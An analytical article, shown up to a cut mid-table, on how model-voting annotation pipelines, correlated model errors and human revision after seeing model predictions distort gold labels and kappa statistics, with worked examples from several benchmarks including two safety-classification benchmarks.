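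If the two checkers agreed on every assessment in a report and neither asked for an expert, all its labels became gold. This happened with 83 reports. The other 56 went to four experts, who worked in two pairs. The pairs agreed on 28 of these, and all four experts settled the remaining 28 by discussion.

This saved a lot of expert time, but both checkers had seen the same GPT-4 output. If they approved the same wrong figure and agreed on the rest of the report, no expert would see it. In reports that did reach the experts, the spreadsheet highlighted only rows that were disputed or flagged as unclear, so the experts could overlook an error that both checkers had approved in another row. The 48% estimate for rule errors is probably too high for these checkers, who had two training sessions and a practice round, but the project did not plant errors to measure their miss rate.

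The experts' decisions provide only limited reassurance. They agreed with one of the two checkers in 97% of cases, but they had seen both checkers' answers when deciding which was right, so they too were doing dependent verification.

The researchers acknowledge that agreement between two non-experts does not guarantee a correct label, and that people may have tended to confirm the choices of GPT-4 or an earlier annotator. They advise users in doubt to keep only the reports that experts reviewed. That would exclude 83 reports (60%) and probably make the benchmark harder, because the remaining reports are those on which the checkers disagreed or asked for help. If experts labelled a random sample of the 83 without seeing the earlier answers, the results would show whether excluding them is necessary.

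## Pipelines in which models vote and people settle disputes

In the emissions dataset, experts saw only the reports on which two checkers had disagreed or asked for help. Many benchmark builders now let language models do this first sorting. The work usually has three steps:

1. Two or more models label every item separately, following the same instructions.
2. Where the models agree, their label becomes the gold label. People may check a sample of these items.
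3. Where the models disagree, a person chooses the label, or another model does so as adjudicator.

This saves labour because people see only the disputed items. It depends on the assumption that a label is probably right if several models give it.

Earlier pipelines used a single model and had to find doubtful labels another way. In a method Megagon Labs presented in 2024, a language model labels each item and explains its choice. A verifier program then scores each label using 150 features of the text, the label and the explanation, and people relabel the items with the lowest scores. The lab also found that showing these people the model's label made them less accurate when the label was wrong. This is a particular risk in step 3, because people there label the items that models are most likely to get wrong.

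### How much of the gain comes from people?

*A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a pipeline that used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on 2,770 pieces of code in 277 programming languages. People reviewed an item if the models' labels differed or their reported confidence was low.

There were four tasks. The first two were yes-or-no questions about whether the code was JavaScript and whether it was for web development. The third had five fixed categories, such as "frontend" and "database". In the fourth, the models proposed their own categories for code that fitted none of the five.

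| | JavaScript? | Web development? | Five categories | Open categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of best single model (o1) | 98.6% | 92.9% | 85.7% | 45.2% |
| Accuracy of whole pipeline | 98.1% | 95.5% | 94.1% | 85.5% |
| Items that people reviewed | 0% | 7% | 33% | 67% |
| Accuracy on unreviewed items | 99.1% | 95.2% | 91.5% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy on reviewed items | – | 96.7% | 100% | 96.0% |

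With five categories, the pipeline beat the best model, o1, by 8 points and the weakest, GPT-4o, by 32. The lead over o1 is uncertain because the pipeline's score has a margin of error of 8.6 points. With open categories, the pipeline was almost twice as accurate as o1.

However, the pipeline had human help and the single models did not. If people had reviewed the same share of items, chosen at random, with the same accuracy, and o1 had labelled the rest, the labels would have been about 90% accurate with five categories and 79% with open ones. Human work alone could therefore explain about 5 of the 8 points gained over o1 with five categories, and 34 of the 40 with open ones. Using disagreement to choose which items people reviewed would account for the rest.

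The figures for open categories are slightly inconsistent. If people reviewed 67% of items, accuracies of 96.0% on those items and 83.6% on the rest should average 92%, not 85.5%. At 92%, the benefit of choosing items by disagreement would be about 13 points instead of 6.

Yuan and colleagues report that the pipeline reduced annotation time by 100%, 92%, 66% and 32% on the four tasks. These numbers are close to the shares of items that nobody reviewed, and they do not report how long reviews took. Reviewers had to consider the models' answers and reasoning, so a review may have taken more or less time than labelling from scratch, which took about three minutes.

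Two software developers made the reference labels, and a third settled their disagreements. The developers could use AI tools as needed, so the labels were not blind, and this may have raised the scores of both the models and the pipeline. The reviewers had also seen model answers, so their near-perfect accuracy may partly reflect the same influence.

### What the kappas in CUE-Bench compare

*Surfacing the Unsaid* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CUE-Bench, a benchmark of implied emotion in Chinese built with a much larger pipeline. Each item has three main labels: a stance, an intent and an emotion. The stance combines the feeling that the words express with the one they imply, and has nine possible values. There are eight possible intents, such as politeness and irony, and 25 possible emotions.

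Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen2.5-72B, labelled 60,000 candidate items, which then took one of four routes:

| What happened | Items | Who chose the gold label |
|---|---|---|
| The two models agreed | 20,000 | The models |
| They disagreed and people reviewed the item | 10,000 | People who had seen both models' labels |
| They disagreed and an adjudicating model gave a stable answer | 21,823 | The adjudicating model |
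| They disagreed and the adjudicating model changed its answer | 8,177 | Nobody; the item was dropped |

People therefore chose only 19% of the 51,823 labels in the benchmark, although Zheng and colleagues describe the final labels as "human-validated".

The adjudicating model could only pick one of the two existing labels, so it could not correct an item when both were wrong. It judged each item twice, with the labels in opposite orders, and an item stayed in the benchmark only if both answers matched. This removed items where the model's choice changed with the order, but not items where it chose the same wrong label both times.

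The adjudicator chose the same label as the human reviewers on 89% of the items they reviewed. But the reviewers had usually picked from the same two labels as the adjudicator, so the 89% does not measure how often someone labelling blind would have reached the adjudicator's answer.

Results were much worse on the kind of language the benchmark is meant to test, utterances that use neutral words to imply something negative. On 62% of these utterances in a check of 1,500 disputed items, the adjudicator either changed its answer when the order changed or contradicted the human label.

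Zheng and colleagues estimate that about 1,600 labels, or 3.1% of the benchmark, remain uncertain. That estimate is probably too low. The two models agreed on 20,000 labels, and experts found 92 of 100 sampled from that group acceptable, which already implies about 1,600 bad labels. If the adjudicator was wrong on 11% of its items, those errors would add another 2,400, for a total of almost 8% of the benchmark. Dropping the adjudicator's unstable answers should have reduced its error rate, but the study does not show by how much. The experts could also see the labels they were checking, so they may have overlooked some errors.

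The benchmark's kappas come from a separate test, in which experts relabelled 300 of the 10,000 items that people had reviewed:

| | Expert A and gold label | Expert B and gold label | Reported average κ | Average κ where stance matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.55 | – |
| Intent | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Emotion | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

The averages are reported as inter-annotator agreement, but each compares an expert's labels with the gold labels, not with another expert's. This comparison can be useful if the experts did not see the models' labels, because it then tests assisted labels against unassisted ones. By that test, the gold labels for intent and emotion are hard to reproduce.

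The study also reports Krippendorff's alphas of 0.52, 0.34 and 0.31 for three annotators. The text mentions three experts, but the detailed results list only two, so the third "annotator" may be the gold label.

The much higher values in the last column exclude every item on which the stance labels differed. Those items are probably the most ambiguous, so 0.79 and 0.67 describe an easier part of the sample. No kappa covers the 81% of the benchmark whose labels came from models.

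DeepSeek-V4-Flash is also one of the six models that the researchers tested on CUE-Bench. With plain prompts it had the highest average score, 0.333 against 0.326 for the runner-up. The lead is small and may have nothing to do with the model's part in the labelling, but ruling out that influence would require a separate ranking on blind labels. The same uncertainty applies to other benchmarks whose gold labels come from a panel of models.

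### Can a model settle the disputes?

Negi and colleagues had a firmer standard for judging an adjudicator because their review datasets already had human labels. They compared the final annotations, which the best of their three models wrote, with those produced by simple voting rules.

In the easier task, an opinion had three parts: its target, the words that express it and whether it is positive, negative or neutral. The adjudicator's effect depended on the model:

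- With models of about 4 billion parameters, it raised F1 by 1.5 to 3.8 points over the best single annotator.
- With models of about 30 billion, the gain was 0.5 to 1.8 points.
- With models of about 14 billion, it made the results worse. On one set of restaurant reviews, F1 fell from 63.4 to 61.7.

The 14-billion-parameter model was the only adjudicator that did not write out long reasoning before answering. When a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model adjudicated the same annotations, F1 on those restaurant reviews rose to 66.5. In the harder task, which added a category to each opinion, adjudicators of every size beat the best annotator, by up to 12 points.

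One voting rule kept an opinion only if at least two of the three models gave exactly the same answer. With the smallest models, 75% of the opinions it kept from one set of restaurant reviews matched the human labels, but only 33% did for laptop reviews in the harder task. The best single model's figure for the laptop reviews was 13%, so agreement was a sign of correctness, even though two thirds of the agreed answers were wrong by the human standard. The rule also found only 6% of the opinions that people had marked.

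### When models agree with each other more than with people

High kappa between models sometimes goes with accurate labels. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?*, van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues (2026) had seven models classify bioassays (laboratory tests of how a substance affects a biological system). On 1,097 assays, every pair of models had a kappa above 0.9, and the majority label matched the existing database label 96% of the time.

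On a second set of 226 assays, κ was still above 0.8 for all but one of the models. But the models' majority vote matched only 65% of the labels from outside contributors, compared with 86% of a more trustworthy set, which scientists from the original experiments had reviewed. The agreement between models was little indication of these differences.

Some of the mismatches were errors in the databases. In the first set, the models' majority vote contradicted the database on 43 assays. The more trustworthy labels covered 29 of these and agreed with the models on 17. A senior curator also reviewed 17 of the 43, agreeing with the models immediately on six and on another six after reading the models' evidence, which may have anchored those later judgements.

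The models also made some of the same mistakes. The classification rules count a single-celled organism as an organism, not as a cell. Several models labelled an assay of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* "cell-based", even though their output mentioned that the parasite has only one cell. Adding more models to the vote would not have helped if the new models had made the same mistake.

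*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, because people settled the reference labels without seeing the models' answers. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged why students had gone wrong in 100 mathematics tutoring conversations. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between models but only 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the human reference. The models' majority vote had a kappa of 0.57 with the reference, below that of the best single model.

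All three models tended to conclude that the student had a mistaken mathematical idea. People labelled 21 of the conversations as having too little information for a diagnosis, while each model gave that label to only 9 or 10. In one case the recording cut off before the student finished, yet all three models diagnosed a mistaken idea. The reference labels are also uncertain, since the two people who made them had an initial κ of 0.59. Random human errors would lower the models' agreement with people, but would not make all three models favour the same diagnosis.

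The gap is even clearer when the right answer is a record of what someone did. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used an online forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. Eight models judged whether each of 6,032 replies had changed the poster's mind, and half of the replies had. Kappa between the models and the posters' marks was 0.08 to 0.18, so the models were right on only 54% to 59% of replies, while kappa between models was 0.19 to 0.55.

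If the models had agreed only because each sometimes recognised the right answer, kappa between them would have been at most about 0.05. Most of their agreement must have come from something else they shared. Chen and colleagues found one likely source in the models' preference for replies that stayed close to the original post. People were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new vocabulary.

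Models that disagree with people are not always wrong. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three people with three models on labels for harmful conversations. For non-violent crime, the people failed to agree unanimously about 30% of the time and the models about 8%. The researchers examined all 91 cases in which the majority of people and the majority of models disagreed about intent, and found two systematic kinds of human error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a large test on which all 37 models were marked wrong. On some of them, the models had chosen the same answer because the test was flawed.

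### How shared errors get through

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are wrong together on a yes-or-no question:

share of items both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and only the first term remains.

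Suppose that two models are each right 80% of the time on two equally common labels. The pipeline accepts every label on which they agree, and people settle all the disputes correctly:

| Error correlation | κ between models | Items sent to people | Accepted labels that are wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 32% | 6% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 22% | 11% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 13% | 16% | 86% |

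As the models' errors become more correlated, the labels get worse, even if each model is as accurate as before and the people make no mistakes. Kappa rises and people have fewer disputes to settle, so the pipeline seems to improve. If the pipeline accepts only the items on which the models agree, the errors they share stay in the dataset.

Correlations of this size are realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models that judged which of two replies was better. Among ten such judges, built from five smaller models with two prompts each, the average error correlation was 0.21. The researchers convert this to an effective number of independent judges:

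effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes. This does not mean that three or four judges would be as accurate as ten.

Three leading models from different companies were more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly more often than one of them alone.

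Models make the same mistakes partly because developers train them on much of the same text and often refine them with similar methods. Some models are also directly related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined questions with three wrong options, where two models that are both wrong would choose the same option a third of the time by chance. Two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, chose the same wrong option in 97% of such cases. Some items, such as the sentences that two parsers misread in the same way, also make a particular error likely.

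Choosing models from different companies does not reliably prevent them from making the same errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's. Gorbett and colleagues read true-or-false judgements from the internal activity of 15 openly available models. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the judgements another way, that share was slightly higher for mixed pairs.

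Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of a leading model and a smaller one had an average correlation of only 0.07. But the smaller models also made more mistakes. A group of eleven models of both kinds was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the majority vote of the three leading models alone.

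### Checking the items on which models agree

If people check only disputed items, they don't learn whether the labels the models agreed on are correct. In the five-category code task, reviewers were right on every item they saw, so all the remaining errors were in labels the pipeline accepted without review. Checking a random sample of agreed items would reveal such errors, especially if people labelled the sample without seeing the models' answers.

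The sample needs to include enough of the rare labels. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had four models label Bengali social media comments, with instructions to answer "no" if unsure whether a comment was sarcastic. All four answered "no" for about 96% of comments. Fleiss's kappa was about zero, because models that almost always answer "no" will usually agree by chance.

In a separate set of 500 comments, people found 35 sarcastic ones, and the models missed an average of 75% of them. A pipeline that accepts unanimous answers would mislabel every sarcastic comment that all four models missed. A random check of 100 comments would contain only about seven sarcastic ones, too few to measure the problem well. The problem shows up in kappa but not in raw agreement, which the pipeline uses to decide what to accept.

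Some shared errors show up without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, depending on the dataset. It cannot find the others, because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one does not contradict itself.

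## Two safety benchmarks labelled with models and used to grade models

Companies use language models to detect unsafe conversations, and researchers build benchmarks to measure how well the models do this. Two such benchmarks from 2026 used models to help produce their gold labels. For AICompanionBench, one person labelled chatbot conversations, then revised the labels after seeing model predictions. For BabelSafe, several models chose the labels and people checked a sample.

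Both designs have practical advantages. AICompanionBench contains 2,123 real conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, collected from Reddit. Anyone who labels that many conversations will make mistakes, and model predictions show where to look for them. BabelSafe covers 13 language settings and draws its rules from 17 laws, guidelines and policy documents. The Chinese part alone has 157 rules, so paying experts to label every item would be expensive. Models can also apply a written definition more consistently than people.

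The risk is that both benchmarks grade models on how well they agree with labels that other models helped to choose.

### What the kappa of 0.59 measures

To build AICompanionBench, Ren and colleagues first used models to screen the conversations. One annotator then put each conversation into one of nine categories: eight kinds of harm, such as manipulation and verbal aggression, or "no harm". Six open-source models did the same, and their combined labels agreed with the annotator's at κ = 0.59. The annotator then reviewed the labels, using model predictions as a reference, and decided the gold labels.

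The 0.59 therefore measures agreement between one person and a group of models before the revision. It does not measure agreement between people, and it does not apply to the final labels. With only one human annotator, the labels cannot show whether another person would reach the same answers.

The kappa does give an estimate of how much there was to revise. If chance agreement was between 11% (nine equally common categories) and 30%, the annotator and the models disagreed on about 610 to 770 conversations (29% to 36%).

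It can't show who was right. In one conversation, a user and Replika role-play a scene in which members of a group attack one another over a lost "sacrifice". The gold label is "no harm", and Ren and colleagues count the answer "physical aggression" as a false alarm. But the definition they gave the models covers any simulated physical force that could cause injury and makes no exception for role-play. Both answers are defensible. The models also had to choose a single category, so two reasonable judges could disagree about a conversation that contained both threats and manipulation.

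### Revising disputed labels always raises agreement

Medical researchers had the same problem when comparing a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. Some used a third test to settle the cases where the two disagreed, then corrected the older test's results and recalculated the agreement. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, advises against this in its 2007 guidance.

Its example has 220 patients. The two tests agree on 211 of them (95.9%). A reliable third test, used on the other nine, shows that the older test was wrong on eight. Correcting those eight raises the apparent agreement to 219 patients (99.5%). But both tests were also wrong about seven other patients, whom nobody rechecked because the tests agreed. The corrected results therefore show the new test detecting 45 of 46 patients with the condition (98%), when it really detects 44 of 51 (86%).

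Agreement can only rise, because the procedure can turn disputes into agreements but not the reverse. The FDA points out that agreement would rise even if a coin flip settled the disputes.

The same arithmetic applies to kappa. Suppose the annotator changes only disputed labels and adopts the models' answer on a share r of them. If chance agreement stays about the same,

κ(after) = κ(before) + r × (1 − κ(before)).

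If kappa started at 0.59, an annotator who settled every dispute by coin toss would raise it to about 0.80. One who conceded three quarters of the disputes would raise it to 0.90, but neither value would be evidence of better labels.

Ren and colleagues do not report how many labels changed or in which direction. The annotator clearly did not accept every prediction. On the 465 conversations with a final label of "no harm", the 20 graded models gave a harmful label 35% of the time on average, with rates from 3% to 90%. But these 465 exclude any conversation that the annotator relabelled from "no harm" to harmful to match the models. If that happened often, the models raise false alarms more often than the benchmark shows.

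### What revision can do to a ranking

Revision can fix an annotator's mistakes while introducing the models' mistakes. Suppose an annotator revises 1,000 labels and adopts the models' answer on 100 of them, correcting a wrong label in 60 cases and replacing a right label with a wrong one in the other 40. The revision was worth doing because it produced a net gain of 20 correct labels, but it also produced 100 more matches with the models.

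Those 40 new errors matter most when researchers rank models. A graded model gains four percentage points if it makes the same 40 mistakes and loses four if it answers those items correctly. On AICompanionBench, the best model leads the next two by three points, 86% to 83%.

The graded models almost certainly include some that influenced the labels, or closely related models. Fifteen of the 20 belong to the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families, whose models are mostly open. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, GPT-4 scored much higher when the gold labels came from people who had seen its suggestions, but those people had not first chosen their own labels, which they might have kept.

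Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) provide a closer parallel in *EduPanel*. They built an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts first rated 12 videos without seeing the judge's scores. A researcher then read the experts' ratings, their discussion and the judge's commentary, and set the gold scores.

The judge ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers also tried it with a GPT model from OpenAI, and measured each version's average error against the gold scores and against the experts' blind ratings:

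| Model behind the judge | Error against gold scores | Error against blind expert ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| GPT | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The two versions are nearly tied on the blind ratings. On the gold scores, which the researcher set after seeing Gemini's commentary, GPT's error is almost twice Gemini's. Treebanks made by correcting one parser's output similarly favoured that parser.

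Some of Gemini's lead may be deserved. In a video about meiosis, a form of cell division, the narrator places the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Gemini caught the mistake. Dong and colleagues found 16 gold scores that had moved at least 0.8 points from the experts' average towards Gemini's judgement, but they caution that some may reflect disagreement among the experts rather than missed errors. The gold score differed from Gemini's in 47% of cases, so the researcher was not just copying Gemini.

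The comparison would have been fairer if the researcher had seen both models' commentaries without being told which model wrote each. GPT would then have had the same chance to point out mistakes the experts had missed.

The experts also rated the videos again after seeing Gemini's scores. Their average error fell by 0.14 points against the gold scores, which Gemini had helped to set, but by 0.05 to 0.10 points against four standards based only on blind ratings.

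### Which records would separate corrections from new errors?

To tell whether a revision improved the labels, researchers need to know, for each item, the first label, the prediction the annotator saw, the final label and the right answer.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had all four. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. The experts became more accurate overall, but in about 7% of cases they changed a correct first estimate to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice from the AI. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on it less.

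The researchers could tell these harmful changes from the helpful ones only because they had kept the first estimates and knew the right answers. Safety labels have no laboratory result to check against. The nearest substitute is to have a new group of people choose between the old and new labels without knowing which is which.

The direction of the changes is useful but can mislead. If most revisions moved from "no harm" to a harmful category, the annotator might have adopted the models' false alarms or might have overlooked real harm the first time. People can also revise mostly in one direction when no model is involved. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled texts without seeing the model's prediction or the original label, then discussed the cases on which they differed. Of the label changes that followed, 69.3% were in the same direction, from one particular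 label to another. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of finding contradictions, because one expert had often missed something that the other had noticed.

A second look can also improve labels without a model's help. To measure that effect, the annotator could revisit some disputed conversations with the model's predictions visible and others, chosen at random, with them hidden. Dong and colleagues made no such comparison and acknowledge that practice may explain part of their experts' improvement.

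The simplest figure to publish is the kappa between the first labels and the final ones. Gao and colleagues published it when they revised labels for what a sentence reveals about its speaker. For the speaker's gender, kappa was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian and below 0.1 in English and Chinese. The researchers had rewritten the guidelines and deliberately chosen many items on which a model disagreed with the old labels, so the low values do not mean that the new labels are unreliable. Across all languages, only about 6% of the sentences ended up labelled "male" and 4% "female". When a label is that rare, changing a small share of the items can bring kappa close to zero, so the low values do not mean that most labels changed either. Researchers should therefore publish the number of changes in each direction alongside the kappa.

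### BabelSafe: models choose and people check

BabelSafe used language models at almost every stage. Models extracted safety rules from the regulatory documents, wrote requests that broke each rule, and rewrote them as similar requests that complied. Five models then judged each text against its rule as "safe", "unsafe" or "ambiguous". BabelSafe took the majority answer as the gold label and dropped texts without a majority.

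BabelSafe checked its labels on a sample of 1,040 items, 20 of each of four types in each language setting. Ten people judged whether each item broke its rule. Their instructions gave them the text and the rule but not the models' answer, so they appear to have judged blind. On this point BabelSafe has better evidence than AICompanionBench, even though no person chose any of BabelSafe's gold labels.

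On average, 81.6% of the individual human judgements matched the gold label. This is raw agreement, so it includes matches that would occur by chance. The scores of the tested models imply that about half the items are unsafe in three of the four types. Someone guessing would match half of those labels, which makes it possible to estimate kappa:

| Type of item | Human judgements that match the gold label | Estimated κ |
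|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| Requests rewritten to sound legitimate | 82.8% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot responses | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Requests altered to fool a safety filter | 82.8% | 0 |

The builders made the items in the last row only from unsafe requests, so the gold label should always be "unsafe". When one side uses a single label, kappa treats all agreement as chance, so the zero in that row does not mean that the labels are bad. A person who answered "unsafe" every time would match every gold label, so these items can show whether people recognise a violation, but not whether they can tell violations from harmless requests. They still make up a quarter of the 81.6% average.

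The responses are the weakest part. The builders designed them to lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, so some disagreement is expected. The majority view of the ten people matched the gold label on 82.7% of the 260 responses. On the other 45, people either split evenly or mostly disagreed with the models. If every gold label were right and people's mistakes were random, this would have happened on only about 28. People therefore seem to consistently read some responses differently from the models. The five models could agree on such a response because they share a mistake, as groups of models often do.

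The builders had ten judgements for every sampled item but did not report how well the ten people agreed with one another. Without that figure, it is harder to tell whether the low match on responses comes from unclear items or from labels that most people reject.

Dropping texts without a majority label also makes the benchmark less ambiguous than the problem it represents. The FDA warns against dropping unclear test results because a study without the difficult cases overstates how well a test will perform.

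### What a written rule adds

Whether a conversation contains manipulation depends partly on the reader's idea of manipulation. BabelSafe's labels cover a narrower question, whether a text breaks one stated rule. Agreement that comes from reading the same rule is legitimate, and anyone who doubts a gold label can check the text against the rule.

The rule may still be a poor summary of the law. When the builders repeated the extraction five times in five languages, 98.6% of the original rules reappeared with the same meaning. The process is therefore repeatable, but the same model with the same instructions could repeat a misreading. Legal professionals compared a sample of the extracted rules with their sources and rated them 4.4 out of 5 on average. They saw the model's version while judging it, so they may have missed some omissions, as people who check existing answers often do.

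BabelSafe's builders gave the rule only to models designed to accept one, a minority of those graded, and asked the others whether the text was safe in general. But some rules cover matters that an ordinary safety filter has little reason to flag, such as hiding a required notice that content is AI-generated. A low score may therefore mean that the filter was asked a different question. Even BabelGuard-7B, which the builders trained themselves, fell from an F1 of 0.66 to 0.54 on responses when they withheld the rule.

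BabelGuard-7B was trained on items labelled the same way as the test items. It matches roughly 97% of the gold labels on simple requests, compared with 88.1% for people. The people were not experts and some may have been careless, so the model may often be right where they were wrong. It may also have learned the tendencies of the models that chose the labels.

BabelGuard-7B leads other filters by much more on BabelSafe than elsewhere. On BabelSafe's requests rewritten to sound legitimate, it has an F1 of 0.90, while PolyGuard-Qwen, a rival filter, has 0.34. On six older safety benchmarks, their averages are 0.82 and 0.77. Familiarity with the rules explains part of the difference. An earlier version of BabelGuard-7B scored 0.69 on rewritten requests involving rules that were missing from its training and not shown to it during the test. That is still about twice PolyGuard-Qwen's score on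 the full set of rewritten requests, so the rest of the lead must come from something else, such as real skill, familiarity with the style of the generated requests or a shared bias in the labels. The builders could test for a shared bias with existing data by scoring every filter against the majority human answer on the 1,040 items that people judged.

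## Published kappas and what each one measures

In BabelSafe, people matched 83% of the labels on requests altered to fool a safety filter, but the estimated kappa was 0 because the gold labels for those requests were all the same. Published kappas can be low for a similar reason, or high because the annotators started from the same draft. To interpret a kappa, a reader needs to know who was compared, what each had seen before deciding, and how common each label was.

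### A kappa that depends on two items

Khan and Farea (2026), in *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes*, built a benchmark that tests whether a program can find the right business records for a request, such as creating a purchase order. They generated 251 candidate queries, each with suggested labels naming the records it needs. Two annotators, a human author and Anthropic's language model Claude, then accepted, revised or rejected every candidate.

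The two agreed on whether to keep 250 of the 251 candidates, but κ was only 0.665. The person rejected one candidate and Claude rejected two, which is enough to rebuild the table:

| | Claude: keep | Claude: reject | Total for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: keep | 249 | 1 | 250 |
| Person: reject | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total for Claude | 249 | 2 | 251 |

Raw agreement is 250/251, or 62,750/63,001. Chance agreement is (250 × 249 + 1 × 2) / 251² = 62,252/63,001. Therefore

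κ = (62,750 − 62,252) / (63,001 − 62,252) = 498/749 = 0.665.

This value depends on two candidates. If Claude had kept the one the annotators disagreed on, κ would be 1. If both annotators had kept the one they both rejected, κ would be 0, even though they would still have agreed on 250 of 251 candidates.

A kappa for the choice between accepting and revising would be more informative, because each annotator revised about 60% of the candidates. The published totals don't show how often they revised the same ones, so agreement on all three options could be anywhere from 22% to 97%.

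The annotators agreed on all 415 labels for the candidates that both kept, which Khan and Farea report as κ = 1.000. Both annotators had seen the suggested labels, and the researchers say the figure measures "agreement on corrections, not independent labelling". Kappa may also be undefined here, because if both annotators approved all 415 labels, chance agreement is also 1 and the formula gives 0/0. Khan and Farea do not say whether the annotators jointly rejected any.

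These kappas also leave out important parts of the benchmark. The paper describes all 288 queries as having two annotators, but the first 80 had only one. For queries about a chain of business steps, the researchers rebuilt the gold labels from links one author had written by hand between steps and records. Their search method improved results mainly on these queries, so the kappas do not test the labels behind the main result. A better check is that an author rewrote 12 of the 45 links from scratch and all 12 matched, though that author knew the material and may have remembered the originals.

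### How a common label lowers kappa

Suppose two annotators work independently and each labels 95% of harmful items and 95% of harmless items correctly. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, however many items are harmful. But kappa falls as harmful items become rarer:

| Harmful items | Raw agreement | κ | Prevalence-adjusted κ | Agreement on "harmful" |
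|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 91% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.81 | 66% |
| 2% | 90.5% | 0.25 | 0.81 | 30% |
| None | 90.5% | 0.00 | 0.81 | 5% |

The last column is agreement on one label:

agreement on a label = 2 × items both give it / (2 × items both give it + disputed items)

This falls because most uses of "harmful" become false alarms, and the annotators rarely raise those on the same item. In the last row, every use is a mistake, and two people who marked a random 5% of items as harmful without reading them would produce the same figures.

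The prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement at one half when there are two labels. It then equals 2pₒ − 1, which is raw agreement on a different scale. PABAK is still 0.81 in the last row, where the annotators have shown no ability to tell the labels apart. Gwet's AC₁, another popular alternative, would be about 0.90 there. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape* recommends reporting PABAK alongside Cohen's kappa because PABAK ignores how common each label is and assumes that neither annotator favours a label more than the other does.

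Researchers often call high agreement with a low kappa the "kappa paradox". *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 on a rating scale where annotators gave identical scores 78.6% of the time, but 0.91 for a count whose values were well spread. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was 0.000 on some subsets because one annotator gave every item the same label. The paper relies on raw agreement and AC₁ to conclude that the annotators were reliable. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its test sets were deliberately uneven.

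*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) interprets the same pattern differently. Three language models answered "no" for nearly every item in one category, so they usually agreed, but the low kappa showed that they disagreed about which items deserved a "yes". This interpretation is more useful when a benchmark is meant to find rare cases, such as harmful conversations. A low kappa means there is little evidence that the annotators can recognise those cases, although it does not prove that most labels are wrong.

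*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* advises checking the kappa of each label, which can reveal a label that annotators apply inconsistently. With only two labels, both have the same kappa, so agreement on each label is more informative.

### Three experts who rejected different labels

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studies records of AI agents working on scientific problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each record, such as hypotheses, tests and evidence, and linked related steps. Three experts then marked its labels and links in a sample of 25 records as correct or incorrect.

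The experts' verdicts agreed 92.6% of the time, but κ was only 0.067, averaged over three pairs of experts, with separate kappas for steps and links. The researchers attribute the low value to the large majority of verdicts being "correct". They rely instead on a PABAK of 0.853, which they describe as substantial agreement.

The published percentages imply these counts:

| Expert | Labels and links reviewed | Marked incorrect |
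|---|---|---|
| First | 976 | 95 (9.7%) |
| Second | 975 | 5 (0.5%) |
| Third | 759 | 17 (2.2%) |

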